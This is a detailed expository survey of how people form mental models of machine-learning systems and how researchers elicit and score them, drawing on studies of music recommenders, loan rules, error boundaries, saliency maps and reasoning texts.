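# Users' mental models of machine-learning systems: how explanations form them and how researchers elicit them

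## What a mental model of a machine-learning system is

A mental model is a person's internal representation of a system, which they use to explain what it does and predict what it will do next. People have mental models of thermostats, lifts and software. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, took up the idea in the 1980s and now apply it to programs that learn from data, such as recommenders, image classifiers and chatbots. What someone believes about such a program affects how far they rely on it and whether they catch its mistakes. Researchers cannot observe those beliefs directly, so they ask questions and compare the answers with what the program does.

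In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) played each of 17 people up to eight songs picked for them by a prototype music recommender, and gave them paper sheets that explained the choices. One sheet, "What the Computer Knows", listed every feature of a song that the system could use, such as tempo and loudness, and lyrics were not on the list. One participant had already read the sheet several times when she asked whether the computer had access to a song's lyrics and considered them. The researcher declined to answer, so she read the sheet again and decided that it probably did not. All 17 participants at some point assumed that the recommender had information it lacked, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

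The list was accurate and complete, but people still inferred things that were not on it. Perhaps they drew on what they knew of human listeners, who do attend to the words. Because a reader's beliefs can differ from the explanation they were given, researchers who want to know those beliefs have to elicit them directly.

The recommender is a learned system, meaning that a training procedure fitted its behaviour to data and no programmer wrote that behaviour out as rules. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) describe such programs as ones "whose behavior only becomes fully specified after they learn" from a user's data. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a mental model in a form that others can examine. This definition is close to the one in Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, the proposal for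 a 2027 workshop on the subject. The researchers used elicitation when they asked participants, after every song, why they thought the system had recommended it. The question about lyrics also revealed a belief, though nobody had planned it.

### The explanations that users see

People often see a machine-learning system's outputs alongside some explanation of them. One kind of explanation, a feature attribution, gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, are one way to calculate these numbers. Suppose a recommender puts the chance that a listener will like a song at 50% when it has neither the song's tempo nor its loudness, 60% with only the tempo, 70% with only the loudness and 90% with both. (In practice, the method usually fills in a missing feature with values from other songs.) Adding the tempo raises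 the estimate by 10 points if it is added first and by 20 if it is added after the loudness, so its Shapley value is the average, 15 points. For loudness the increases are 20 and 30, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the 40 points between 50% and 90%. With more features, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added. A lay reader could easily mistake the 15 points for how much the estimate would fall if the song were slower.

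Similarly, a saliency map shades the regions of a picture that contributed most to the output. Rules instead state conditions, such as recommending a song if its loudness and tempo are above set values. Other explanations show cases that the system treats as similar to the one in question, such as songs, patients or loan applicants, and the user has to find the pattern. Kulesza and colleagues did something like this when they showed participants a set of listeners with similar tastes and the artists those listeners played. Written reasons explain the output in a sentence or two of ordinary language. They may come from a person, a template or a language model, and they may not match the system's computation.

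A local explanation describes why a system gave one particular output, and a global explanation describes how it behaves across all its inputs. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) link local explanations to the user's question "What did it just do?" and global ones to "How does it work?" In the music study, the sheet "Why this Song" was local and changed with each recommendation, while the flow chart "How It All Works Together" was global. The form of an explanation does not always determine whether it is local or global, though saliency maps are nearly always local. A rule may cover a single loan decision, a short decision tree may represent a whole system, and attributions averaged over thousands of inputs become a global ranking of features.

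### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik introduced the idea of a mental model in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). According to AURA Lab's *Mental Models*, Craik proposed that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality and runs it to anticipate events. Philip Johnson-Laird's book *Mental Models* (1983) developed this into a theory of reasoning in which people reach conclusions by building and manipulating models of a situation rather than by applying formal rules, as a logician would. Later experiments found the systematic errors that the theory predicted.

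In the same year, Donald Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* applied the idea to machines. It reports on experienced users of pocket calculators who thought aloud while they solved arithmetic problems. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on machines that needed no clearing. Some said that the calculator sometimes misses a press, and others that the second and third presses clear additional registers. On one type of calculator, two presses were necessary. Norman thought the habit sensible, because it works on every calculator and users don't have to remember what each one needs. From cases like this he concluded that mental models are incomplete, unstable and usually inaccurate but still useful, that people confuse similar devices, and that they have little ability to "run" a model in their heads.

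In *On Looking into the Black Box* (1986), Rouse and Morris defined a mental model as what allows a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. Experimenters can use this definition because they can ask a person to do each of these things and record the result.

Norman's chapter also introduces notation for a system and the models of it. He calls the system a person uses the target system, t. A conceptual model, C(t), is a representation of the system that a teacher, designer or scientist devises, meant to be accurate, consistent and complete. The user's mental model is M(t). The researcher's conceptualization of that mental model is C(M(t)), which Norman calls "a model of a model". In the music study, t is the recommender as it ran, and the explanation sheets convey C(t), much simplified in some versions. M(t)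 is whatever the participant believed about the recommender. The researchers ended up with C(M(t)), in the form of transcripts and questionnaire answers that they had sorted into categories such as correct and incorrect mentions of song features.

A study can only produce C(M(t)), the researcher's conceptualization of a user's mental model. When a participant's recorded account disagrees with the system, the participant may be wrong about the system, the question may have been unclear, or the researcher may have misread the answer. Someone who says that a recommender "goes by the mood" may mean the feature that the software measures as energy, or may think that the machine has feelings about the song. Silence is also ambiguous. If the participant in the opening case had not asked her question, the researchers might have had no sign that she had thought about lyrics.

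Hoffman and colleagues reserve the similar-sounding term "user model" for the computer's model of the person, such as the profile of a listener's tastes that a recommender keeps.

### Functional, structural, analogical and human-like models

A functional model is a mental model of what a system does and how to use it, and a structural model is a mental model of how the system works inside. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tried to give each of 48 people one of these models before they wrote a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. For the functional model, half of them watched a video of about four minutes explaining that the Tab key brings up suggested continuations and that an instruction box lets the writer steer these. For the structural model, the other half watched a video of about nine minutes, which added that a large language model generates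 candidate suggestions from the text already in the editor and that the software filters them before it shows any. The difference should matter when the suggestions are poor. Writers in either group can press Tab again, but those with the structural model also have a reason to rework the preceding sentence, because they know the language model continues from it.

These two categories came from research on devices and ordinary software, and they do not cover everything that people think about AI. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited mental models of AI systems and found that some also used analogical and human-like framings. This finding concerns the kind of model that a study's method assumes, so it is partly about researchers. For example, participants who are asked what a chatbot resembles will answer with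 comparisons.

With an analogical model, a user predicts what the system will do by comparing it to something familiar. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions experiments in which researchers described a chatbot to users as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional, and measured how warm and competent it seemed to them. Each comparison creates different expectations, since people might expect a toddler, but not a book, to learn from a correction. With a human-like model, a user attributes a mind to the system, with motives, feelings or a will. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) treats autonomy and sentience as separate parts of such models, and cites earlier work in which beliefs about a chatbot's motives shaped trust. The categories overlap, since comparing a system to a toddler is an analogy to a human.

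Whether a human-like mental model is a mistake depends in part on what the user does with it. "It tries to please me" is a poor description of a language model's internals, yet it may predict quite well that a chatbot will agree with a bad idea. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), however, argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that mental models carried over from human teamwork systematically misdescribe generative AI, because these systems combine superhuman performance on some tasks with brittle failures on others. If a colleague excels at one task, that is some evidence that they can do a similar one, but the same inference is much less safe with a language model.

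### Folk theories, trust and attitudes

A folk theory is an informal explanation, often shared among many people, of how some kind of technology works. One example is the belief that phones listen in on conversations to choose advertisements. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues complain that researchers use "folk theory" and "mental model" interchangeably, which makes it unclear what a study is about. A workable distinction is that a folk theory concerns a class of systems, while a mental model concerns a particular one. The review of 88 studies found much the same split in why researchers elicit mental models, with some evaluating what people know about a specific system and others probing lay theories of a whole class. People draw on their general idea of "AI" when they form a representation of a particular program. But a folk theory of recommenders can be roughly right about most of them and wrong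 about the one a person is using, and researchers can check beliefs against a definite system only when those beliefs are about a particular one.

Trust is a willingness to rely on a system, and an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of it. Neither includes the person's beliefs about what the system does. Hoffman and colleagues therefore propose separate measures for users' understanding, their trust and their satisfaction with an explanation. Their working hypothesis is that good explanations lead to good mental models, which lead to appropriate trust and better performance. The writing experiment by Rismani and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that these links always hold. They had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Participants who had watched the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters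 contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that these participants trusted the assistant too much.

That result calls for some caution, because differences in native language could account for some of the errors. Only 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, against 67% of the other group, though this difference was not statistically significant. An eight-person pilot also found the opposite pattern, with errors in 11% of the suggestions its structural group accepted and 22% of those its functional group accepted. The experiment is still a good reason not to infer how careful people are from how well they understand a system, though it does not establish that understanding makes them careless.

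### Why a learned system is harder to model than a device

A calculator's designer can say what the CLEAR button does, so an accurate C(t) exists before anyone uses the machine. The music recommender's designers could describe its training procedure exactly. For each participant, the system found the 15 listeners with the most similar tastes among some 200,000 users of Last.fm, a music service. It then took 1,500 songs that these listeners had played and 1,500 that dissimilar listeners had played, and fitted 100 decision trees to tell the two sets apart. But the designers did not decide how loud a song had to be to count as promising. The system learned that from the data, separately for each participant, so the 17 people in the study were in effect forming models of 17 different classifiers. Even the most faithful version of the "Why this Song" sheet could show only a small sample of the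 trees, and a modern language model is far larger than 100 decision trees.

Schulz associates Craik's concept of a mental model with symbolic AI, the approach that prevailed until the 1980s and held that minds and computers are both systems of symbols. The rules of a symbolic program are written down, so a user's account of the program can be checked against them. With a machine-learning system, someone must first work out what a correct account would be before the user's account can be checked.

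The system may also change. Kulesza and colleagues' earlier recommender, an internet radio station, changed its choices as users gave it feedback, and developers retrain or replace many commercial systems without the user noticing. People's beliefs change more slowly, and the same researchers note that people may keep a mental model even when they know of evidence against it. A mental model that was once accurate can therefore later be wrong, even if the user has forgotten nothing.

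Such errors can do more harm when a system acts on a user's behalf. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software which files to ignore. It is natural to carry this belief over from one tool to another, much as Norman's subjects carried the habit of pressing CLEAR extra times from one calculator to another. The extra presses were harmless, but the programmer may send confidential data to an outside company.

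## What makes a mental model accurate

According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate a system, and understand its limits. A user can have some of these abilities without the others, so anyone who calls a mental model accurate has to say by what standard. There are at least four possible standards: whether the user can predict the system's outputs, can name the inputs that matter, knows how those inputs combine, or knows where the system fails.

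An invented example shows how far the standards can diverge. Suppose a lender's system approves a loan if the applicant has both a high income and a clean credit record, or has a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not. User A believes a high income or a guarantor is enough, while User B believes an applicant needs all three. An applicant either meets each condition or does not, so there are eight possible combinations.

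| High income | Clean record | Guarantor | System | A predicts | B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| no | yes | no | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| yes | no | no | refuses | **approves** | refuses |
| yes | yes | no | approves | approves | **refuses** |
| no | no | yes | approves | approves | **refuses** |
| no | yes | yes | approves | approves | **refuses** |
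| yes | no | yes | approves | approves | **refuses** |
| yes | yes | yes | approves | approves | approves |

(Bold marks a wrong prediction.)

### Predicting the outputs

The agreement rate is the probability, over a stated distribution of inputs, that the user's prediction equals the system's output. Write f(x) for the system's output on input x, m(x) for the user's prediction and D for the distribution of inputs. Then

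agreement rate = P(m(x) = f(x)), where x follows D.

The measure is the total probability of the cases in which the mental model and the system match. If the eight cases are equally likely, A agrees with the system on 7 of them, or 87.5%, and B on 4, or 50%. Yet only B includes every factor the system uses, because A omits the credit record.

The system approves five of the eight cases, so a person who knew nothing about it and always said "approved" would agree with it more often than B does. An agreement rate should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common output.

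The result also depends heavily on D. A is wrong only about applicants with a high income, a blemished credit record and no guarantor. If they make up 2% of all applicants, A's agreement rate is 98% regardless of how the rest divide among the other seven cases, even though A ignores the credit record. In a prediction test with 20 randomly chosen applicants, A would have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score. But if another lender attracted mostly people with high incomes, blemished records and no guarantor, A would be wrong about most of its applicants and B would be right about them. The system and both users' beliefs are the same for both lenders. A researcher who chooses the test cases is choosing D, and a test with equal numbers of each case is much more likely to reveal A's mistake than a random sample of the first lender's applicants.

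### Naming the inputs and knowing how they combine

An input matters if changing it alone can change the output. By this test, all three conditions matter to the lender's system, but not equally. The credit record matters only for applicants with a high income and no guarantor, and income matters only for those with a clean record and no guarantor. Having a guarantor matters for everyone except applicants with both a high income and a clean record. B's list of inputs is correct, but it doesn't show these differences. A includes income and leaves out the record, although the two have the same influence when all eight cases are equally likely.

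People seem to learn a system's inputs more easily than the way it combines them. In the music study, Kulesza and colleagues found that participants mostly talked about song features and rarely about how the recommender used them. One participant thought a song was recommended solely because of where it fell on the loudness scale, though the system combined many features over 100 decision trees. The researchers suggest that features were easier to grasp because the sheets explained them with concrete examples.

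Knowing exactly how the inputs combine is the most demanding of these standards, because anyone who meets it can also name the inputs and, given time, work out every output. Nobody could meet it in their head for a system of 100 trees. It can also miss knowledge that people have but can't express. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who watches one may understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards but be unable to put it into words. Similarly, a loan officer with years of experience might predict the system's decisions very well but describe its rule poorly.

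### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza and colleagues borrowed the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from formal logic to describe how faithful an explanation is. In logic, a deductive system is sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. An explanation is sound to the degree that its content is true of the system it describes, and complete to the degree that it covers all of that system.

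The researchers varied completeness and soundness separately. To reduce completeness, they showed some participants only 5 of the 15 similar listeners whose tastes the recommender had used. To reduce soundness, they trained a single decision tree to imitate the outputs of the 100 trees, and described that tree on the "Why this Song" sheet as if it were the recommender. The least sound version used a tree with only one feature.

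The same terms can describe what a user believes. A mental model is sound to the degree that its beliefs are true, and complete to the degree that they cover the system. Someone who believes only that a guarantor is enough has a perfectly sound mental model of the lender's system, but can't use it to predict what happens to the four kinds of applicant without a guarantor. B's beliefs cover every input, but B is wrong that applicants need all three conditions. A's mental model is incomplete because it leaves out the credit record. This omission also makes it unsound, because it implies that a high income is enough.

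Beliefs are harder to count than written statements. "A high income or a guarantor is enough" could be one false belief, or one false belief and one true one, and the choice affects the score. Soundness and completeness also don't measure how much a mistake matters. Leaving out the credit record makes A wrong in one case in eight, while leaving out the guarantor would make a user wrong in three.

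### Knowing where the system fails

A user can also compare what the system does with what it should do. Someone who knows the lender's rule exactly may not know which approved borrowers will fail to repay. But a loan officer who has noticed that low-income borrowers often default on guaranteed loans knows when to overrule the system, even if they know nothing else about its rule.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this knowledge a mental model of the system's error boundary, a function that maps each input to whether the system's output is correct. It differs from the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different outputs. Users have to form their idea of the error boundary from the features they can see, which may not be the ones the system uses. For instance, a doctor may know whether a patient takes their medicine, while the software has only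 the health records.

The researchers tested how well people learn an error boundary with a game set on an assembly line. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had to decide whether each object was defective, and an AI called Marvin recommended an answer. A worker who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button instead gave the right answer but earned nothing. With these payoffs, accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random so that workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and had to learn when Marvin made mistakes to earn money.

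In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. The researchers traced how one worker discovered this. She first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to overrule it on those too. After another mistake on a red circle, she worked out that colour was irrelevant, and she made few errors from about round 45.

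Workers did better when a single combination of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when two combinations were needed. They generally did worse as the number of visible features grew. Randomness in the errors also made learning harder. If Marvin was sometimes right about objects that fitted the pattern, but never wrong about the others, workers still improved over time. If Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the objects outside the pattern, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can differ quite a bit in value to their users, and that developers should sometimes give up a little accuracy to make errors more predictable.

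I would put less weight on the 50% than on the rest of the results.

When Marvin erred on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, accepting its answer on those objects earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so even workers who had learned the pattern had little reason to accept. Some workers who seemed not to have learned it may have just been cautious. The researchers also hired only 25 workers for each condition. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless workers, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are.

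Outside such games, people can be badly wrong even about how often a system errs. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, cite an experiment in which participants expected the system to be right in 67.3% of cases, when it was right in 42.9%. Knowing the true rate would not have been enough, because a user who correctly expects a system to fail half the time, but is wrong about which half, will overrule it exactly when it is right.

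Developers can try to tell users about the error boundary directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes "behavior descriptions", details of how a system performs on particular subgroups of cases. Developers first have to find those subgroups by testing, and sometimes the data for this do not exist. For example, a lender sees which approved borrowers default but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Developers also have little research on which errors users learn most easily. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of error.

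### Can a partly false model count as understanding?

Philosophers disagree about whether every false belief should count against the user, as it has so far, because scientists often understand things through models they know to be false.

On the traditional view, a false account explains nothing. Páez describes one argument for this view, which is that if explanations could be false, the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston would count as a genuine explanation. He also quotes an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. If someone believes that vandals burned down their house, when the cause was faulty wiring, they don't understand why it burned down. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports a related complaint about machine learning from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" and that people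 should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions.

Páez replies that a model can be partly false and still help people understand something. An underground map distorts distances and the routes of the tunnels, but passengers can rely on it as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false. Páez calls such models "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and adds that whether a model is true enough depends on what it is for.

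The house and bridge examples can largely be reconciled, because the false belief about vandals concerns the cause of the fire, whereas the errors in Newtonian physics make no practical difference to a bridge. Sullivan builds on the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory that a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result. For example, the ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they did not interact, and it succeeds at low pressure and high temperature because their interactions hardly matter under those conditions. Sullivan contrasts it with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much further. That simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

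Explanations of machine-learning systems could resemble the gas law or the nitrogen model. Sullivan discusses the philosopher Will Fleisher's (2022) argument that feature attributions resemble the gas law because they simplify the system, pick out the features that made a difference, and focus on one causal pattern. She objects that this describes what the methods aim to do and leaves open whether they succeed, and she suggests tests that would settle this. Under her "map" rule, the simplified model must give the same output as the original for every input, an agreement rate of 100%. Under her "elimination" rule, removing the features that the simplified model treats as irrelevant must not change the original system's decision.

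Sullivan concludes that two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, are at risk of failing both. In one comparison, the best method reached only about 85% agreement with the original system, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers deliberately manipulated the system so that both methods hid the feature that mattered most. Their result shows that the methods can mislead, but not how often they do. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly.

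Her rules also help in judging A, who treats the credit record as irrelevant. For applicants with a high income and no guarantor, changing the record changes the decision, so A's simplification fails the elimination rule in two of the eight cases. In one of these, A correctly predicts that the applicant, who has a clean record, gets the loan, but is wrong to think that the income was enough.

Whether A's model is true enough depends on who relies on it. A broker whose clients all have clean records loses nothing by relying on it, but an applicant with a bad record who asked A how to get a loan would get bad advice. Páez also requires that people who use a simplified model know where it fails, and A doesn't know this. This seems the right condition for users' beliefs. Someone who uses A's rule as a rough guide, knowing that it sometimes fails, understands the system better than A does, even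 if both make the same predictions.

Páez is much less tolerant of people who know only which inputs go with which outputs. Patterns in past data may not hold in the future, and a user who doesn't have some grasp of how the model works can't tell whether they will. If the lender began advertising to people with poor credit records, A's 98% could fall sharply without any change in the system or in A's beliefs. Páez grants that good outputs may be all that users need from book and film recommendations.

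Others think that faithfulness to the system gets too much attention. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) points out that users can find a faithful account of a model's internals opaque or arbitrary, and that an explanation's value depends partly on how people interpret it. But the paper also warns against user-friendly explanations that have little to do with what the model did. Its argument applies more to designing explanations than to judging beliefs, since a belief's usefulness may be a good reason to teach it but does not make it accurate.

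Understanding a system is also different from using it to understand the world. In earlier work, Sullivan argued that people can learn about a phenomenon from a model whose workings are opaque to them. The obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. As Jensen (2026) summarises her view in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, a model without that evidence explains only how the phenomenon could come about. Even a user who knew the lender's rule perfectly would need data on repayments to learn whether guarantors make default less likely.

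### Language models and agents

The lender's system is an easy case because it has only eight possible inputs, two outputs and a rule that fits in a sentence. Language models, and the agents that developers build from them, have far more possible inputs and outputs, and no rule that short describes their behavior.

Users' predictions are hard to score against a chatbot's outputs because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose it refuses a request 70% of the time. A user who knows this and always predicts a refusal will match its responses 70% of the time, and no user can do better. A user who predicts refusals at random, at the correct rate of 70%, will match them only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A low agreement rate may therefore reflect the system's randomness rather than the user's ignorance, so it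 would make more sense to ask users for probabilities. Researchers also have to decide when two differently worded replies count as the same output, and to state a distribution over everything that people might type.

The inputs are also harder to identify. A reply can depend on the whole conversation, on company instructions that the user never sees, and, if the system is an agent, on any files or web pages it opens. A programmer who expects .gitignore to hide files from a coding agent is wrong about the agent's inputs but might still predict nearly everything it does.

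Nobody has a full account of how the inputs combine to compare with the user's. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, specify its calculations, but no one can turn them into a complete list of plain statements about its behaviour. Davis and colleagues point out that, in machine learning generally, developers can test a model against data with known answers but usually have no known correct explanation of the model. They recommend measuring whether an explanation helps people do a task, by giving one group the model's output and another the output with the explanation. This avoids the need for a correct account, but it measures only whether the explanation is useful, and an explanation that leaves people with a false belief can still help them do the task.

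The error boundary is hard to learn for similar reasons. Many requests have no single right answer, and an agent's early mistake may show up only many steps later. Failures that look scattered to the user will resemble Marvin's random errors more than the small circles. Updates also change the boundary. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which replacing a system with a more accurate one could make people and AI perform worse together, because the new version made mistakes where users had learned to trust the old one. They suggest training new versions to avoid such mistakes. Strictly speaking, findings about how well users understand a chatbot apply only to the version they used.

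Researchers can still check individual beliefs. To find out whether a coding agent can read a file listed in .gitignore, they can list a harmless file there and ask the agent what the file contains.

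## How explanations change what users believe about a system

Users have beliefs about a system before they read any explanation of it. An explanation can change these beliefs, but users also add to it, apply it to cases it does not cover, and find reasons to keep their earlier beliefs. No experiment described here follows the same people through the whole process, so the evidence for each step comes from a different system and a different group of participants.

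### Expectations before any explanation

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) studied office workers in a university's human resources department for six weeks. They mounted screens outside four managers' offices that showed, on a scale from red to green, whether it was a good time to interrupt the manager. The software estimated this from activity on the manager's computer, nearby wireless networks and sound in the office. Staff already judged this for themselves by looking at whether the door was open, listening for talking and sometimes checking the manager's online calendar. The software could not sense the door and did not use the schedule in the calendar, but the calendar was one of the inputs that staff most often believed it used.

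Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) argue in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people who know nothing specific about an AI expect it to judge as they would themselves, a general rule that would explain such guesses. To test this, they showed 41 people 89 photographs, each with two possible labels, one of them correct, and asked which label an image classifier had chosen. The researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the classifier got wrong, so it was right about only 30 of them, but participants still picked the correct label 73% of the time.

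The result fits the theory that people expect the AI to answer as they would, but it also fits the simpler theory that people expect the AI to be right. Most people can easily name what is in these photographs, so both expectations lead to the same answer. Testing people with photographs they tend to mislabel would distinguish between the two theories.

### How far an explanation shifts a belief

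Another 46 people did the same task with a saliency map of each photograph. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reader compares this map with the maps they would have drawn themselves, one for each label. Suppose the labels are "toaster" and "quill". If the map highlights an area the reader would have marked for a quill, they will lean towards thinking the classifier chose "quill".

The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence:

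P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, e is the map and c is a label, and the sum runs over all the labels on offer. P(c | x) is the reader's belief before seeing the map, and p(e | c, x) is how strongly they would expect this map if the classifier had chosen c. That expectation falls exponentially as the map becomes less like the reader's own:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ(1 − s_c))

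The similarity s_c is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern and 0 when their highlighted areas do not overlap at all. The constant λ, which the researchers fitted to the data, sets how much a mismatch counts. With only two labels, a and b, the formula reduces to

P(a | e, x) / P(b | e, x) = [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] × exp(λ(s_a − s_b))

In an invented example, a reader starts out 70% sure of "toaster" and 30% sure of "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.8 to the one they would draw for a quill and 0.3 to the one they would draw for a toaster, and λ is 4. The odds on "quill" then rise from 3:7 to about 3.2:1, so the reader is now 76% sure of "quill". Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so a map that looks equally odd under both labels changes nothing.

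To find out what maps people would draw, the researchers asked two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, to mark the important regions of each photograph for one of the labels, and then averaged the drawings. The saliency maps raised correct predictions by about 14 percentage points where the classifier had made a mistake, but lowered them by about 3 points where it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the classifier less well with the map than without it. The formula's predictions showed a similar overall pattern and correlated with participants' answers for individual photographs at 0.86.

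That correlation probably overstates how well the formula works. Even without a map, people tended to predict the classifier well when it was right and badly when it was wrong, so their starting beliefs alone would produce some of the correlation. A more informative test is whether the formula predicts answers better than those beliefs do, and it did when the researchers fitted λ to 88 photographs and predicted the answers for the one they had left out. It also did better than a version that added up the differences between the maps pixel by pixel. But the formula describes the average answer of a group, and an average can shift smoothly while some people change their minds completely and others not at all.

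### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

Readers also draw conclusions about matters that an explanation does not cover. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 adults in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of models that predicted someone's risk of a disease:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
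- a chart of how one person's prediction would change as two features varied
- a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change that would have led to a different prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them as true or false. The bar chart, for example, showed how much the model relied on body mass index (BMI) and insulin, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the risk. The correct response to a statement that higher values raised the risk was therefore "cannot infer".

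Participants did fairly well on the statements that the explanations settled, correctly judging 85% for the two-feature chart, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They did much worse on the open statements, for which the right response was "cannot infer". Even for the counterfactual, where they did best, only 39% chose that response, and picking one of the three responses at random would give 33%. Across the study, participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, when it was right for four. Those who got more of the settled statements right were not significantly better at recognising the open ones, and people who drew unsupported conclusions were often more confident than those who did not.

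Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. Their data only partly support this. Participants overinterpreted the two charts more than the counterfactual explanation, but not significantly more than the model itself, which they understood worst.

A conclusion can be true even if the explanation doesn't support it. For example, someone who knows that a high BMI is associated with diabetes has good reason to expect a diabetes model to reflect this, even if the bar chart doesn't show the direction of the effect. The questions may also have created some of the beliefs they measured, since a participant might not have thought about the direction until reading a statement about it.

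Explanations in ordinary words have gaps too. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers naturally take each sentence to follow from the ones before. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences a later one depends on. They took reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote for school maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as depending on the deleted one. They turned off random word choice in the models so that only the deletion could cause a change.

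Eighty people then answered 50 questions. In each one, they saw the reasoning up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences it depended on. As a hint, they also saw what the model wrote in place of the target after the deletion. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Their accuracy did not vary significantly with how long they took or how often they used AI. They were right 38% of the time on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on reasoning from Qwen-3. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that people were following a consistent but mistaken idea of how the text worked. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but only about 40% of these popular answers were right.

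In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restated the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it made no difference. The sentence that mattered was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step.

This example also shows a weakness of the method. The 60 metres also appear in the problem, so the model can still get them from there after the deletion. The method can therefore count a sentence as irrelevant even if the model normally uses it, provided the same information is available elsewhere. Readers who chose the restatement may have correctly identified the information the model used but been mistaken about its source. The experiment is better evidence that people cannot predict how changing the reasoning would alter what follows.

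### Generalising from single cases

A correct explanation of one output can lead to false beliefs about other outputs. Suppose the lender in the earlier example refuses someone with a high income, a blemished credit record and no guarantor, and explains that a clean record would have led to approval. That is true for this applicant. But a reader who concludes that the lender approves everyone with a clean record and no one else will correctly predict the decision for only five of the eight kinds of applicant, no better than someone who always predicts approval.

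Xuan and colleagues found that people made a similar unsupported assumption. Participants tended to think that the two features in the chart of one person's prediction were the most important for that person, but the researchers had picked the two at random from the features that the model used.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing explanations so that each corrects a mistake the other could cause. If feature attributions show cholesterol as the biggest contributor to someone's predicted risk of a heart attack, the person may think that lowering their cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual might correct this by showing that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual could suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most,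 but the attributions correct that.

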